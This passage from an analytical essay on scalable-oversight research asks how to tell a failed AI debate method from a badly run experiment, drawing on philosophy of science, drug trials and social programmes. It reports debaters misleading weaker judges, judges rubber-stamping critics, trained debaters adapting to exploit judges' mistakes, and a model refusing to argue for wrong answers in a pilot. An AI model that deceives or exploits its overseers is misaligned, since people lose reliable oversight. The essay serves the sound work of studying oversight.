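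The workspace theory's most damaging failure was that the burst it predicted didn't appear when the picture disappeared. The analysis was probably sensitive enough to detect the burst, because it found that pattern in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. A defender could say that participants weren't paying attention to the disappearance because they were only watching for particular targets. That defence predicts that the burst will appear if people have to respond when the picture vanishes.

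Neither theory's core was at risk because, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, theorists could change the proposed brain regions and keep the mathematical or computational idea. Agreeing on the predictions in advance didn't stop anyone from making excuses, but it prevented either side from later denying that it had made the predictions that failed.

The process in ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* took about seven years, from a meeting in Seattle in March 2018 to publication in April 2025. An oversight experiment on that schedule would report on models that nobody had used for years. But much of the delay came from the pandemic and from collecting brain recordings. Two groups who disagree about debate could write down their predictions in a few days.

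A member of Ought, the organisation that tested decomposition with human workers, has asked for something like this. In a discussion of whether people can split up hard problems, included in *All of jungofthewon's Comments + Replies*, jungofthewon expected that trading real-world examples for and against would go on forever, and was more interested in how alignment researchers could update properly on results. jungofthewon asked what preregistration would look like in their field, and when more structure would lead them further from the truth. John Wentworth, a critic of decomposition, replied that the existing world offers far more evidence than experiments do, and at lower cost. That is true, but when a company is badly run, there is no ready record of whether its staff had the time, instructions and shared goals that the theory of decomposition requires.

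In the same discussion, Rohin Shah quoted a forecast in which he had correctly predicted, before one of Ought's experiments was run, that it would go badly. He had posted the forecast on Facebook, probably not publicly. A shared register would have let everyone compare such forecasts, including the wrong ones, with the results.

### What a fair defence needs

These cases suggest five conditions for blaming the implementation. A serious argument against applying any of them strictly is that young ideas need protection before anyone can test them fairly. For example, in 1974 Lakatos's colleague Peter Urbach argued, with Lakatos's encouragement, that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ by environment was a degenerating programme. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen massively between generations of the same populations, which heredity couldn't explain.

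Anyone who blames the implementation should name a specific fault. Michael and colleagues, for example, traced many of their judges' errors to things the honest debater had missed. Saying that today's models debate badly isn't enough, because that can be said of any imperfect model. With a new method, nobody may know yet what went wrong. Researchers can then say so and carry on working, but they have no grounds for discounting the null result.

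Someone should also be able to measure the fault separately from the result it is meant to explain. Dang's complaint about the letter task met this condition, since anyone could compare the two sets of instructions. Astronomy offers a good example of why an idea may deserve protection even when the fault can't yet be measured. If the Earth circles the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, and Copernicus's followers explained the missing shift by saying that the stars were too far away. They were right, but astronomers didn't measure the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after his book, so a strict rule would have rejected a true defence. Oversight researchers rarely have that problem, though, since they can already count how often a debater finds a planted error.

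Anyone who blames a fault in the implementation should predict what fixing it will change, and the prediction should be one that could fail. A young method may have several faults at once, so repairing one may not produce a visible benefit. The prediction can then be about an intermediate step. In the earlier example of a judge answering 100 questions, debate brought a net gain of 5 or 6 points when the honest debater exposed 60% of the flaws that the judge would have missed. If training raises that share to 90% and nothing else changes, the gain should grow to about 12 points. A defender who blames the debater can predict both the higher share and the larger gain. If the debater gets better at exposing flaws but the judge's gain stays the same, the debater wasn't the main problem.

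Positive results should get the same scrutiny as null results. Discover suspected the critics of the 2016 study of not applying this standard. A null result arguably has more possible causes than a positive one, but that justifies looking harder for faults after a null result only if false positives are rare. Weak opponents may make false positives common in debate experiments. It is safest to choose the checks before seeing the result. Vohs and colleagues did so, and their exclusion rules removed 30% of participants, far more than they had expected. Without those exclusions, the effect would have been 0.08 and statistically significant. They kept to the rules for their main conclusion and reported the result without exclusions as exploratory.

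Finally, someone who believes in the idea should say what result would make them stop blaming the implementation. Vohs and colleagues wrote their conclusion for a null result in advance, but it said only that depletion was less reliable and robust than people had assumed, which few of its defenders would have needed to dispute. A supporter of debate could be more specific. For example, they could agree to stop blaming the debaters if the debaters expose 90% of planted errors and judges still gain less than 3 points over answering alone, in a study large enough to show that the gain is that small.

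The case for protection is strongest against this last condition, since a deadline in 1974 would have ended the environmental research on IQ too early. Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not telling scientists what to do, and that they could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that rules that never require anyone to stop are hardly different from no rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no reply in Lakatos's surviving letters and considers the problem open.

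Part of the answer is that studying an oversight method and relying on it are different decisions. A researcher who has ruled out one implementation fault as the cause of a failure can look for another, and a funder may be right to pay for that. But even when it is fair to blame the implementation, doing so gives a developer no evidence that the method works.

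## How do drug developers tell a wrong idea from a bad trial?

When a trial fails, a drug company has to decide whether to give up the idea behind the drug or only that particular drug. Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein. Pfizer describes a project's starting point as the hypothesis that inhibiting or activating a particular protein might help treat a disease. A trial tests this hypothesis only indirectly, through the effects of one drug. If patients don't get better, the protein may have little to do with their illness, or the drug may never have affected the protein.

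### Pfizer's three questions

Pfizer reviewed 44 of its programmes that had reached a decision in Phase II, the stage at which developers usually first test whether a drug helps patients. Kelly and West (2020), in *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics*, report that the decisions fell between 2005 and 2009 and that only 32% were positive. Most failures came from a lack of benefit, but in 43% of cases the reviewers couldn't tell whether the trial had tested the drug's mechanism adequately. Unwin, Challis and colleagues (2026), in *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, read this as 43% of the failures, or about 13 of 30. If it means 43% of all the programmes, the number is 19 of 44.

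The reviewers concluded that a developer should be able to answer three questions about a drug:

1. Did enough of it reach the place where it was meant to act?
2. Did it bind to its target there?
3. Did binding have the expected biological effect?

*Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* adds that the drug's concentration has to stay high enough to be effective for as long as the treatment requires, and that the change in the target has to be large enough. A drug that can't get from the blood into the brain fails at the first question, and its failure doesn't count against the hypothesis about the brain protein. If all three answers are yes and patients still don't improve, the developer has to doubt either the hypothesis or the trial's ability to detect an improvement.

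According to Kelly and West, Pfizer's successful programmes had studied the mechanism in people, while nearly all the terminated ones had failed to test it adequately. "Nearly all" is hard to reconcile with the 43% figure. The comparison may also make the three questions look more useful than they are, because companies can best measure the targets they understand best, and those targets are probably more likely to succeed anyway.

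AstraZeneca drew similar lessons from its own projects from 2005 to 2010. It began to judge projects by five "R"s: the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. It also tried to build a culture that rewarded "truth seeking". The share of its candidate drugs that got through Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

That is a large improvement, but it is hard to tell which change produced it. *Six decades of evidence* points out that the company changed its target validation, dose modelling, biomarkers, patient selection and safety testing together. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) cautions that the figures cover well-established targets, and that new biology would be a harder test. AstraZeneca also started below the industry average, so some recovery was likely whatever it did.

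### A drug that reached its target and still failed

Substance P is a signalling molecule in the brain that acts mainly on a protein called the NK1 receptor. Stress raises substance P levels in animals' emotional circuits, and mice without the receptor are less anxious. *Neurokinin-1 receptor antagonists as novel antidepressants* (Hafizi, Chandra and Cowen, 2007) describes how researchers came to try blocking the receptor in people with depression. In the first trial, with about 200 patients, 300 mg a day of the blocker aprepitant worked as well as paroxetine, an established antidepressant. A second blocker beat placebo in a trial of about 130 patients.

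Keller, Montgomery and colleagues (2006), in *Lack of Efficacy of the Substance P (Neurokinin1 Receptor) Antagonist Aprepitant*, then reported five larger trials with a total of over 2,500 patients. Neither 80 mg nor 160 mg of aprepitant had beaten placebo after eight weeks in any of them. In one trial, according to Oberpichler-Schwenk's *Aprepitant gegen Depression unwirksam*, patients on the two doses improved by 0.4 and 0.1 points more than those on placebo on a standard depression scale, while patients on paroxetine improved by 2.9 points more.

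Keller and colleagues also showed that the drug had reached the receptors. They gave healthy volunteers aprepitant and a radioactive tracer that binds to the same receptor, then scanned their brains. The more receptors the drug occupies, the fewer are left for the tracer and the weaker its signal. At 160 mg, aprepitant occupied more than 95% of the receptors. Hafizi and colleagues add that doctors use 80 to 125 mg a day to prevent nausea from chemotherapy, so doses in this range clearly have an effect in people. The answer to all three of Pfizer's questions seemed to be yes.

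### Could the trial have detected a drug that works?

If a drug is useless, or if a trial can't detect the drug's effect, the two groups of patients in the trial will do about equally well. A trial may miss an effect because its patients weren't very ill, would have recovered anyway, or didn't take their pills. ICH E10, an international guideline on choosing control groups for drug trials, uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

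Depression trials often can't tell an effective drug from placebo. Krishnan (2002), in *Pathophysiology of Depression*, puts the share of negative trials at 50% for all antidepressants. Merck funded this overview, which was written before Keller and colleagues' results. In one early trial of aprepitant, neither aprepitant nor fluoxetine (Prozac) beat placebo, and Krishnan concluded that the trial permitted no inference about aprepitant. Without the fluoxetine group, the trial would have looked like evidence against the idea behind the drug.

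This is why the guideline recommends a third group on a drug already known to work. To see how much the third group adds, suppose that half of all depression trials have assay sensitivity, and that an effective drug beats placebo in 90% of them. Suppose also that in the other half, any drug beats placebo 5% of the time, by luck. An effective drug would then succeed in 47.5% of all trials, close to Krishnan's figure. A useless drug would produce a null result 95% of the time in either kind of trial.

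| The established drug | Chance of a null if the new drug works | Chance if it doesn't | How strongly a null counts against the new drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wasn't in the trial | 0.53 | 0.95 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Also failed to beat placebo | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Beat placebo | 0.14 | 0.95 | 6.6 to 1 |

The last row is slightly too strong, because both drugs are compared with the same placebo group, so a fluke in that group affects both comparisons. Still, adding the third group more than triples the weight of a null result when the established drug works, and leaves it with almost none when the established drug fails. Paroxetine beat placebo in all three trials in which Keller and colleagues included it.

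The same reasoning applies when two treatments do equally well, since both may work or neither may. If judges score the same with debate as with consultancy, the experiment needs a third group of judges who answer directly, without either method, to show whether debate or consultancy helped.

Paroxetine's success shows only that the trial could detect a benefit of about 3 points with its patients, raters and scale. The trial might still have missed a benefit of 1 point. The result also can't show that the dose of aprepitant was right, and critics later challenged that dose.

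### Was 95% enough?

Keller and colleagues concluded that their results didn't support blocking NK1 receptors to treat depression. Rupniak and Kramer argue in *NK1 receptor antagonists for depression* (2017) that the industry abandoned a valid idea. They think the drug needs to occupy close to 100% of patients' NK1 receptors, and that the large trials used a new formulation at lower doses than the 300 mg that worked in the first trial. Kramer led that first trial, so he isn't neutral.

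The defence could be right, though it sounds like an excuse, especially as Krishnan had given more than 90% as the goal before the large trials reported. Going from 95% to 99% occupancy cuts the receptors still free to receive a signal from 5% to 1%, a fivefold reduction, so the difference is larger than the percentages suggest. There is also no general rule for how much occupancy is enough. Antipsychotic drugs work when they occupy about 60 to 80% of a type of dopamine receptor, according to Unwin and colleagues. Even among drugs that act on the same receptor, NK1, *Netupitant versus aprepitant* estimates that one prevents nausea at about 50% occupancy, while aprepitant may need more than 90% for its full effect.

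If the defence was right, other drugs that fill nearly all the receptors should work. *Results from 2 randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled studies of the novel NK1 receptor* describes two trials of one such drug, casopitant. In the first, with 356 patients, 80 mg beat placebo by 2.7 points, but 30 mg didn't beat it significantly. In the second, with 362 patients, casopitant's 1.7-point lead over placebo wasn't significant, but paroxetine didn't beat placebo significantly either. Researchers also tested another blocker, orvepitant, at two doses that occupied over 99% of the receptors around the clock. In one trial, patients on these doses improved by 2.4 and 2.9 points more than those on placebo. In a second trial of about the same size, the differences were only 1.7 and 0.8 points, and neither was significant.

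So two of the four trials succeeded, one was uninformative, and one found no effect but didn't include an established drug, so we can't tell whether it could have detected one. All six differences given here favour the blocker, which is more than one would expect from the original null results. The surviving idea is narrower than the one people held in 1998, and the evidence for it is mixed, but aprepitant's failure no longer looks like a clear refutation.

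It is still unclear whether the fault lay with the receptor or with the drugs. Yoo, Boo and colleagues (2025) address this question in *Exploring neurokinin-1 receptor antagonism for depression with structurally differentiated inhibitors*. Most of the drugs share a chemical group that might interfere with their action, so they designed blockers without it. Stressed mice given these blockers struggled for longer in standard tests, which researchers treat as a sign of an antidepressant effect. But aprepitant had the same effect in one of the tests, so that test can't show why aprepitant failed in people.

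### Two readings of the amyloid trials

Many researchers believe that Alzheimer's disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid builds up in the brain. Developers spent decades trying to lower amyloid levels, and for most of that time their trials failed. In two trials of the antibody bapineuzumab, with about 2,400 patients, patients on the drug declined as fast as those on placebo. Defenders of the idea could blame the dose, which side effects had limited, and the choice of patients. In one of the two trials, more than a third of the participants who had a brain scan had no significant amyloid.

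Eli Lilly then fixed such faults one after another for its antibody solanezumab. After two failed trials, it ran a third with 2,129 patients, all with mild symptoms and evidence of amyloid. The difference from placebo was 0.8 points on a 90-point scale and not statistically significant. The next explanation was that treatment had started too late, because amyloid was thought to do its damage years before symptoms appear. Another trial therefore gave solanezumab to people who had amyloid but no symptoms, and raised the dose from 400 to 1,600 mg partway through. After about four and a half years, the treated group had declined no more slowly than the placebo group.

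The drug had still failed with better-chosen patients, earlier treatment and a higher dose. But scans showed that amyloid had kept accumulating in the treated group, though more slowly than on placebo. Three newer antibodies removed amyloid. The table gives the reduction in centiloids, a unit in which 0 is typical of healthy young adults and 100 of people with Alzheimer's disease. The benefit is in points on an 18-point scale of symptoms and daily functioning.

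| Antibody | Participants | Amyloid removed, relative to placebo | Slower decline, relative to placebo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gantenerumab (two trials) | 1,965 | 66 and 56 | 0.31 and 0.19, neither significant |
| Lecanemab | 1,795 | 59 | 0.45, or 27% |
| Donanemab | 1,736 | 86 | 0.70, or 29% |

On the favourable reading, the early trials were implementation failures. Their drugs never cleared the amyloid, so the trials couldn't show what clearing it would do. When later antibodies did clear it, patients declined more slowly, and the drug that removed the most amyloid had the largest effect.

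On the unfavourable reading, the newer trials show that amyloid matters little once people have symptoms. Donanemab brought most patients close to a normal scan, yet they kept getting worse at about 70% of the previous rate. Gantenerumab removed about as much amyloid as lecanemab, without a significant benefit. Verubecestat, a drug that stops the body from making amyloid, cut its level in spinal fluid by more than half, but people with early symptoms who took the higher dose did slightly worse than those on placebo. Some of the benefit in the newer trials may not be real, because about one in eight patients on lecanemab and one in four on donanemab developed brain swelling, which could have revealed to them or their doctors that they weren't on placebo.

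The two sides are partly defending different claims. The results support the claim that removing amyloid slows the disease a little, but not the stronger claim that amyloid drives the disease so much that removing it would stop the decline, at least in people who already have symptoms. Defenders of the stronger claim can still argue that treatment came too late, because the early-treatment trial of solanezumab didn't clear the amyloid. *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (Redacción Médica, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the trial TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 was still examining whether treatment before symptoms can delay the disease. That trial uses donanemab, which does clear amyloid, so a null result would be much harder to dismiss than solanezumab's.

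Developers could have learned sooner whether the idea or the trial was at fault. The early bapineuzumab and solanezumab trials didn't require a scan for amyloid on entry, so some patients were treated for amyloid buildup they didn't have. With aprepitant, researchers measured the drug's effect on its target while the large trials were under way, so the later debate could draw on that measurement.

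### Theory failure in social programmes

Evaluators of social programmes drew this distinction long before Pfizer's review. In 1967 the sociologist Edward Suchman wrote that a programme may be unsuccessful because it failed to put its theory into practice or because the theory was wrong. Carol Weiss developed the point in 1972. A programme is supposed to set off a process that produces the result. The programme has failed if it never sets off the process, and the theory has failed if the process occurs but the result doesn't follow.

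Suppose that a school sends teachers to visit pupils' homes so that parents will help their children with reading, and reading scores don't rise. The implementation failed if the teachers never made the visits, whereas the theory failed if the parents started helping every evening and the children still read no better. The failure is harder to classify if the teachers made the visits but the parents changed nothing. Weiss's scheme counts this as a failure of the programme, since the process meant to improve reading never started. But the theory arguably also included the expectation that a visit would change parents' behaviour.

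The same difficulty arises in debate when the honest debater states a correct objection and the judge can't follow it. The fault could lie with this particular judge or with the assumption that weak judges can follow good objections. Which it is depends on whether anyone could supply a better judge who is still weaker than the debaters. A judge as capable as the debaters would solve the problem, but there would then be no reason to hold a debate.

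### The three questions in a debate

In a debate, the drug reaching its site corresponds to the honest debater telling the judge about the flaw in the wrong answer. Binding corresponds to the judge understanding the objection and seeing why it matters. The biological effect corresponds to the verdict changing.

In the earlier example, a judge who would have missed 30 of 100 questions alone got 12 or 13 of them right with a debate. The honest debater had exposed the flaw in 18 of the 30. Suppose the judge could restate the objection correctly in 15 cases and changed the verdict in 13. Then 12 questions were lost because nobody pointed out the flaw, 3 because the judge didn't understand the objection and 2 because the judge wasn't persuaded by it. If the debater found every flaw and the judge responded at the same rate, 8 or 9 more answers would be corrected. A perfect judge with the same debater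 would correct 5 more. The researchers couldn't work out from the final score alone which of the two to improve. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, many of the losses occurred because nobody pointed out the flaw.

An objection can change a judge's verdict without improving it. Medicine has a similar problem. Unwin and colleagues describe bardoxolone, a drug that improved a standard measure of kidney function in Phase II, but its developer later had to stop a trial with over 2,000 patients because too many had heart problems. In a debate, the other side's arguments can push the judge toward the wrong answer. A judge that accepts every objection would pass all three questions for true objections and still be useless, because false ones would persuade it just as easily. In the example, misleading arguments made the judge get 7 answers wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Researchers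 therefore need to ask the same questions about false objections, and hope that the judge registers them without changing its verdict.

Drugs also have doses, which have no close equivalent in debate. If a drug works, a higher dose should usually work better, up to some point, so the evidence for casopitant was stronger because 80 mg did more than 30 mg. The obvious substitutes in a debate are more rounds or longer speeches, but both also give the dishonest side more chances to mislead. If judges do no better with six rounds than with two, the idea may be wrong, or the extra rounds may have helped both sides equally.

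Even real dose curves can be puzzling. Diranersen, a drug against another Alzheimer's protein called tau, did best at 60 mg in a Phase II trial. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that after 96 weeks, patients on this dose had declined 38% less than those who started on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the 18-point scale. *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs* (Bell, 2026) had noted in July that nobody could explain why the higher doses did no better.

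In oversight experiments, it is also harder to measure something without affecting it. A brain scan doesn't change how tightly aprepitant binds, but asking a judge to write down the flaw before giving a verdict may make the judge think harder about it, which could improve the result the check was meant to explain.

The most serious difference is that debaters, unlike drug receptors, can learn to adapt. A debater rewarded for winning will look for whatever persuades its judge, including arguments that exploit the judge's mistakes. Three answers that were good at the start of training may no longer hold at the end. In this respect, antibiotics are a closer comparison than antidepressants. Bacteria evolve resistance, so hospitals keep testing whether a drug still works on the strains they see. Researchers who train debaters would likewise have to keep repeating their checks.

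## How can an experiment show that the method was really tried?

Keller and colleagues knew that aprepitant had reached its receptors because they checked with scans, separately from measuring depression. Such a measurement, which psychologists call a manipulation check, shows whether the experiment produced the condition the researchers intended. A positive control is a condition that researchers already know has an effect, like the paroxetine group that demonstrated the trials' assay sensitivity. A debate experiment can easily include both.

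### Four checks

Suppose a weak judge has to decide whether a stronger model's program works, with a critic's help. To check the critic, researchers can take 100 working programs, plant one bug in each of 50, and have the critic review all 100 with no judge present. If it locates 45 of the bugs and raises false alarms about 5 of the clean programs, it is good enough at finding bugs to serve as the critic. If it locates only 15, a null result with this critic is hardly evidence against debate. Planted bugs may be easier to find than the mistakes models make on their own, so the test is better if it also includes some real mistakes that an expert has located.

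Researchers can check the judge by writing perfect critiques from the answer key. Each critique of a broken program gives an input on which the program fails, the correct output and the line at fault. A judge who still accepts the program would get little from any critic, however well trained. Some working programs also need a false objection, to expose a judge who accepts any objection. The false objections should be as specific as the real critiques and about as long, because some judges favor length. In early runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the critic soon dominated by writing at length, until the researchers set a word limit.

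An expert judge can show whether the debates contained anything useful. If a programmer judges no more accurately with the debate than with the program alone, the weak judge may have had nothing to learn from the debate. This test only works with programs that the programmer can't judge correctly at a glance.

The task also has to leave room for a gain. The floor is the judge's accuracy when shown the proposed answer but no arguments, and the perfect critique gives a practical ceiling. If the floor is 70% and the ceiling is 90%, a gain of 5 points is a quarter of the possible gain. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) adds that researchers need to know what judges initially believed, since a judge who ends up right may have been right before the debate. Two of its AI judges started at about 85% accuracy. Debate raised GPT-5.2 to 90% and lowered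 Claude Sonnet 4 to 79%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant.

### Models that wouldn't lie well

Researchers at New York University used consultancy as a manipulation check. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, in which five judges with no programming experience had to choose between two possible outputs of a short program. The researchers wanted to imitate AI systems that can exploit a person's ignorance, so a consultant arguing for the wrong output should often have fooled the judge.

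In the first pilot, which used GPT-4 Turbo, judges were right in all ten consultancies and eight of ten debates. In the second, which used Claude 3 Opus and harder questions, they were right in nine of ten consultancies and again in eight of ten debates. GPT-4 Turbo argued so vaguely that one consultant, when pressed for evidence, resorted to a metaphorical reading of the code. Claude refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the honest debaters also made more mistakes on them. Giving the dishonest model a doctored record of the program running helped only a little.

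The postmortem's author doesn't count this as a negative result for debate, which is fair, because the postmortem identifies a fault that others could fix, for example by fine-tuning a model to argue for wrong answers. But the scores are weak evidence for that fault. The average confidence figures imply that only two of the ten consultants in the second pilot argued for the wrong output. In the first pilot five did, and none of them fooled the judge. If each had a 40% chance of fooling the judge, all five would still fail about 8% of the time. The bizarre arguments in the transcripts are stronger evidence.

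### When checking makes judges worse

A tool that lets the judge check claims can damage an experiment as well. In 2026 a researcher had an AI model write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times. The debaters could read the description but the judge couldn't. The judge could, however, ask another model, the oracle, whether the text supported particular statements.

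| Judge | No questions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

The table shows the share of debates that the dishonest side won, by the number of questions the judge could ask. Each figure comes from 318 debates, except in the last column, which has only 39. Both judges did worse when they could ask a few questions.

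About 60% of the larger judge's new errors arose because the oracle undermined a true or nearly true statement. For example, the judge asked whether one country had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". This is an implementation failure, and testing the oracle on 50 statements with known answers would probably have exposed it before the debates began. About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors arose because the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater. This is more worrying for debate because people do the same.

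The first column also needs explaining, because the larger judge knew nothing about these continents and still chose correctly in 98% of debates. The dishonest debaters may have argued poorly, or the correct answers may have sounded more plausible to begin with. Having a judge choose between the two answers without a debate would show which.

### The first study of generated answers

The debaters in Elasky and Nakasako's first study were GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, and smaller models from the same families judged them. The coding tasks came from a repaired version of the BigCodeBench benchmark. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The debaters wrote their own answers, and the judge could mark both as right or both as wrong. Debate lost 11 comparisons to consultancy, tied four and won one, by 5 points.

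The manipulation worked in the sense that debate influenced the judge's verdicts. In the coding tasks with two GPT-5-mini answers, the judge accepted 30% of wrong answers when it saw only the answers, 39% after hearing two consultants and 90% after a debate. Consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts the judge gave when it saw only the answers, and debate changed 21%. Three-quarters of the changes after a debate were for the worse.

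The coding tasks left little room for a gain because both GPT-5-mini debaters usually solved them. On the puzzles, both were right in only 44% of rounds, and Elasky and Nakasako found a sign there that better debaters might help. They had the models write four versions of each speech and kept the one that scored highest. When the judge reviewed one GPT-5-mini answer, this raised accuracy after a debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. The pattern was similar with Qwen. But of the eight such comparisons, two significantly favoured debate, two significantly favoured consultancy by about 2 points, and four showed no clear difference.

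Elasky and colleagues later dropped BigCodeBench because too many of its labels were wrong, and they now attribute the 90% figure to these errors. When a broken test marks a correct program as wrong, a judge who accepts that program appears to have been fooled. A fuller review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 original tasks, whereas the first repair had found at most 379. Anyone with the old transcripts could test this explanation by rescoring them against the corrected tests. But label errors in the coding tasks can't explain the whole result. Only 8 of the 16 comparisons used coding tasks, so debate must have lost at least three on the puzzles.

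### What the follow-up measured

In the follow-up, Elasky and colleagues had one model propose an answer and a second copy of the model criticise it, though the critic was free to agree. The judge had to say whether the proposed answer was right. The tasks were programming-contest problems and ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles.

They scored judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who agrees with everything. A judge who accepted every answer from Claude Opus 4.6 would have been right 61% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.38. The measure starts with a separate score for each of the two verdicts:

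$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

For the verdict "right", a hit is a right answer that the judge accepts, a miss is a right answer it rejects, and a false alarm is a wrong answer it accepts. For the verdict "wrong", a hit is a wrong answer it rejects, a miss is a wrong answer it accepts, and a false alarm is a right answer it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts.

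With Qwen3.5-122B as debater, about 74 of every 100 proposed programs were right and 26 were wrong. After consultancy, the judge rejected about 4 of the right programs and accepted 16 of the wrong ones. Its F1 scores were therefore 140/160 for right programs and 20/40 for wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.69. After a debate, it rejected about 3 right programs and accepted 9 wrong ones, which raises macro-F1 to 0.83. This 14-point gain corresponds to about 8 points of accuracy, nearly all of it from rejecting more wrong programs.

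| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (macro-F1) | Correct verdicts the judge had checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
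| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

A poor baseline had inflated the first of these gains. The judge had instructions to treat the proposer's defence as biased and build its own test of the program, so under consultancy it rejected too many right answers. With simpler instructions, the consultancy score rose by 8 points, the debate score hardly changed, and the gain shrank to 7.3 points. Extra text doesn't seem to explain the remaining gain, since adding a second consultant didn't reliably improve results.

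A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly, which debate encourages. Elasky and colleagues replied that, for the first pairing, two judges who guessed at random but accepted answers as often as the real judges did would differ by only about 1 point. They also averaged the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which doesn't reward an even split, and debate was still ahead by 14 points.

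### Why debate failed in two pairings

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions for a gain: the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checks the critic's claims. Neither condition held in these two pairings. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the answer, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than a point better than such a judge.

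In one successful case, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. The critic pointed out that the program accepted totals that were too small. The judge tested this with three nodes and a requested total of 3, and worked out that a three-node tree can't have a total below 5. In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge drew up a table that wrongly gave the program a special rule for 0, and dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

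The checking rates in the table come from Claude Opus, which read between 51 and 89 verdicts for each figure on the coding tasks. Nobody had yet compared its ratings with a person's. Even so, the fall from 82% to 31% is too large for sampling error to explain, and it suggests that having the critic led the gpt-oss judge to stop checking.

The paper's appendix also estimates how large a gain the two failed comparisons could have missed. The standard errors were about 1.2 points for gpt-oss and 1.7 for the smaller Qwen pairing. A gain must be about 2.8 times the standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected, which comes to 3.3 and 4.6 points here. The researchers therefore conclude only that debate brought no gain larger than about 3 to 5 points, which still rules out anything close to the 14 points seen elsewhere.

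### Diagnosis or rescue?

Elasky and colleagues derived the two conditions from the same results that the conditions explain. They acknowledge this, calling the critic's advantage a good explanation of their own experiments, "not a law established at scale". With three successes and two failures, a measure that had nothing to do with debate would still rank all the successes above the failures one time in ten by chance. They also considered other explanations, such as the judge's general ability and how much better each model was at checking answers than at producing them. With three unrelated measures, the chance that at least one would fit is about 27%.

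The first condition is also close to true by definition. In the successful pairings, the judge's score after hearing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own score. Judges that mostly adopt the critic's verdict will score higher whenever the critic is better than they are. In their June update, Elasky and colleagues wrote that the judges were "likely just rubber stamping". The larger Qwen judge accepted 88% of right answers when the critic was right about them and only 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of the questions the critic got wrong may have been harder, but a judge that checked nearly everything for itself would be unlikely to show such a large drop.

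Still, the explanation is better than most excuses because it names faults that anyone can measure without running the full experiment, and it has passed one modest test. The researchers showed the Qwen debates to a judge as large as the debaters. A better judge should need the critic less, and debate's gain over consultancy did fall from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The larger judge also served as a rough version of the expert check. It scored 11 points higher than the smaller judge after consultancy but almost the same after a debate, so the smaller judge was probably already getting most of what the debates offered. The test was modest because the smaller gain would also fit any account in which good judges have less room to improve.

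On the mathematics problems added in June, gpt-oss scored 0.746 as a judge with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, and Elasky and colleagues count this among their five successes in eight pairings. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposed answer, so debate avoided the harm done by consultancy without improving on the answer alone. Debate was clearly better than the answer alone in only four of the eight pairings. The researchers now say that the ability a judge needs depends on the subject, which makes their account harder to refute unless they estimate the required ability before seeing the results.

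A fair test would use new pairings, including critics and judges from different model families, so that some pairings meet only one of the two conditions, the critic's advantage and the judge's checking. The researchers would measure both conditions on a small labelled sample, then publish which pairings they expected to gain. If they named five out of ten and exactly those five gained, luck would be a poor explanation, because a random choice of five would be right one time in 252.

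### Is the judge's accuracy the right thing to measure?

These experiments all assume that a method works if it makes the judge more accurate. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, dispute this with an imagined method called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so under OpenTrust the judge would also be over 90% accurate on them without overseeing anything.

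For training, what matters is whether an AI system earns more by telling the truth than by lying. They propose measuring this directly with the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

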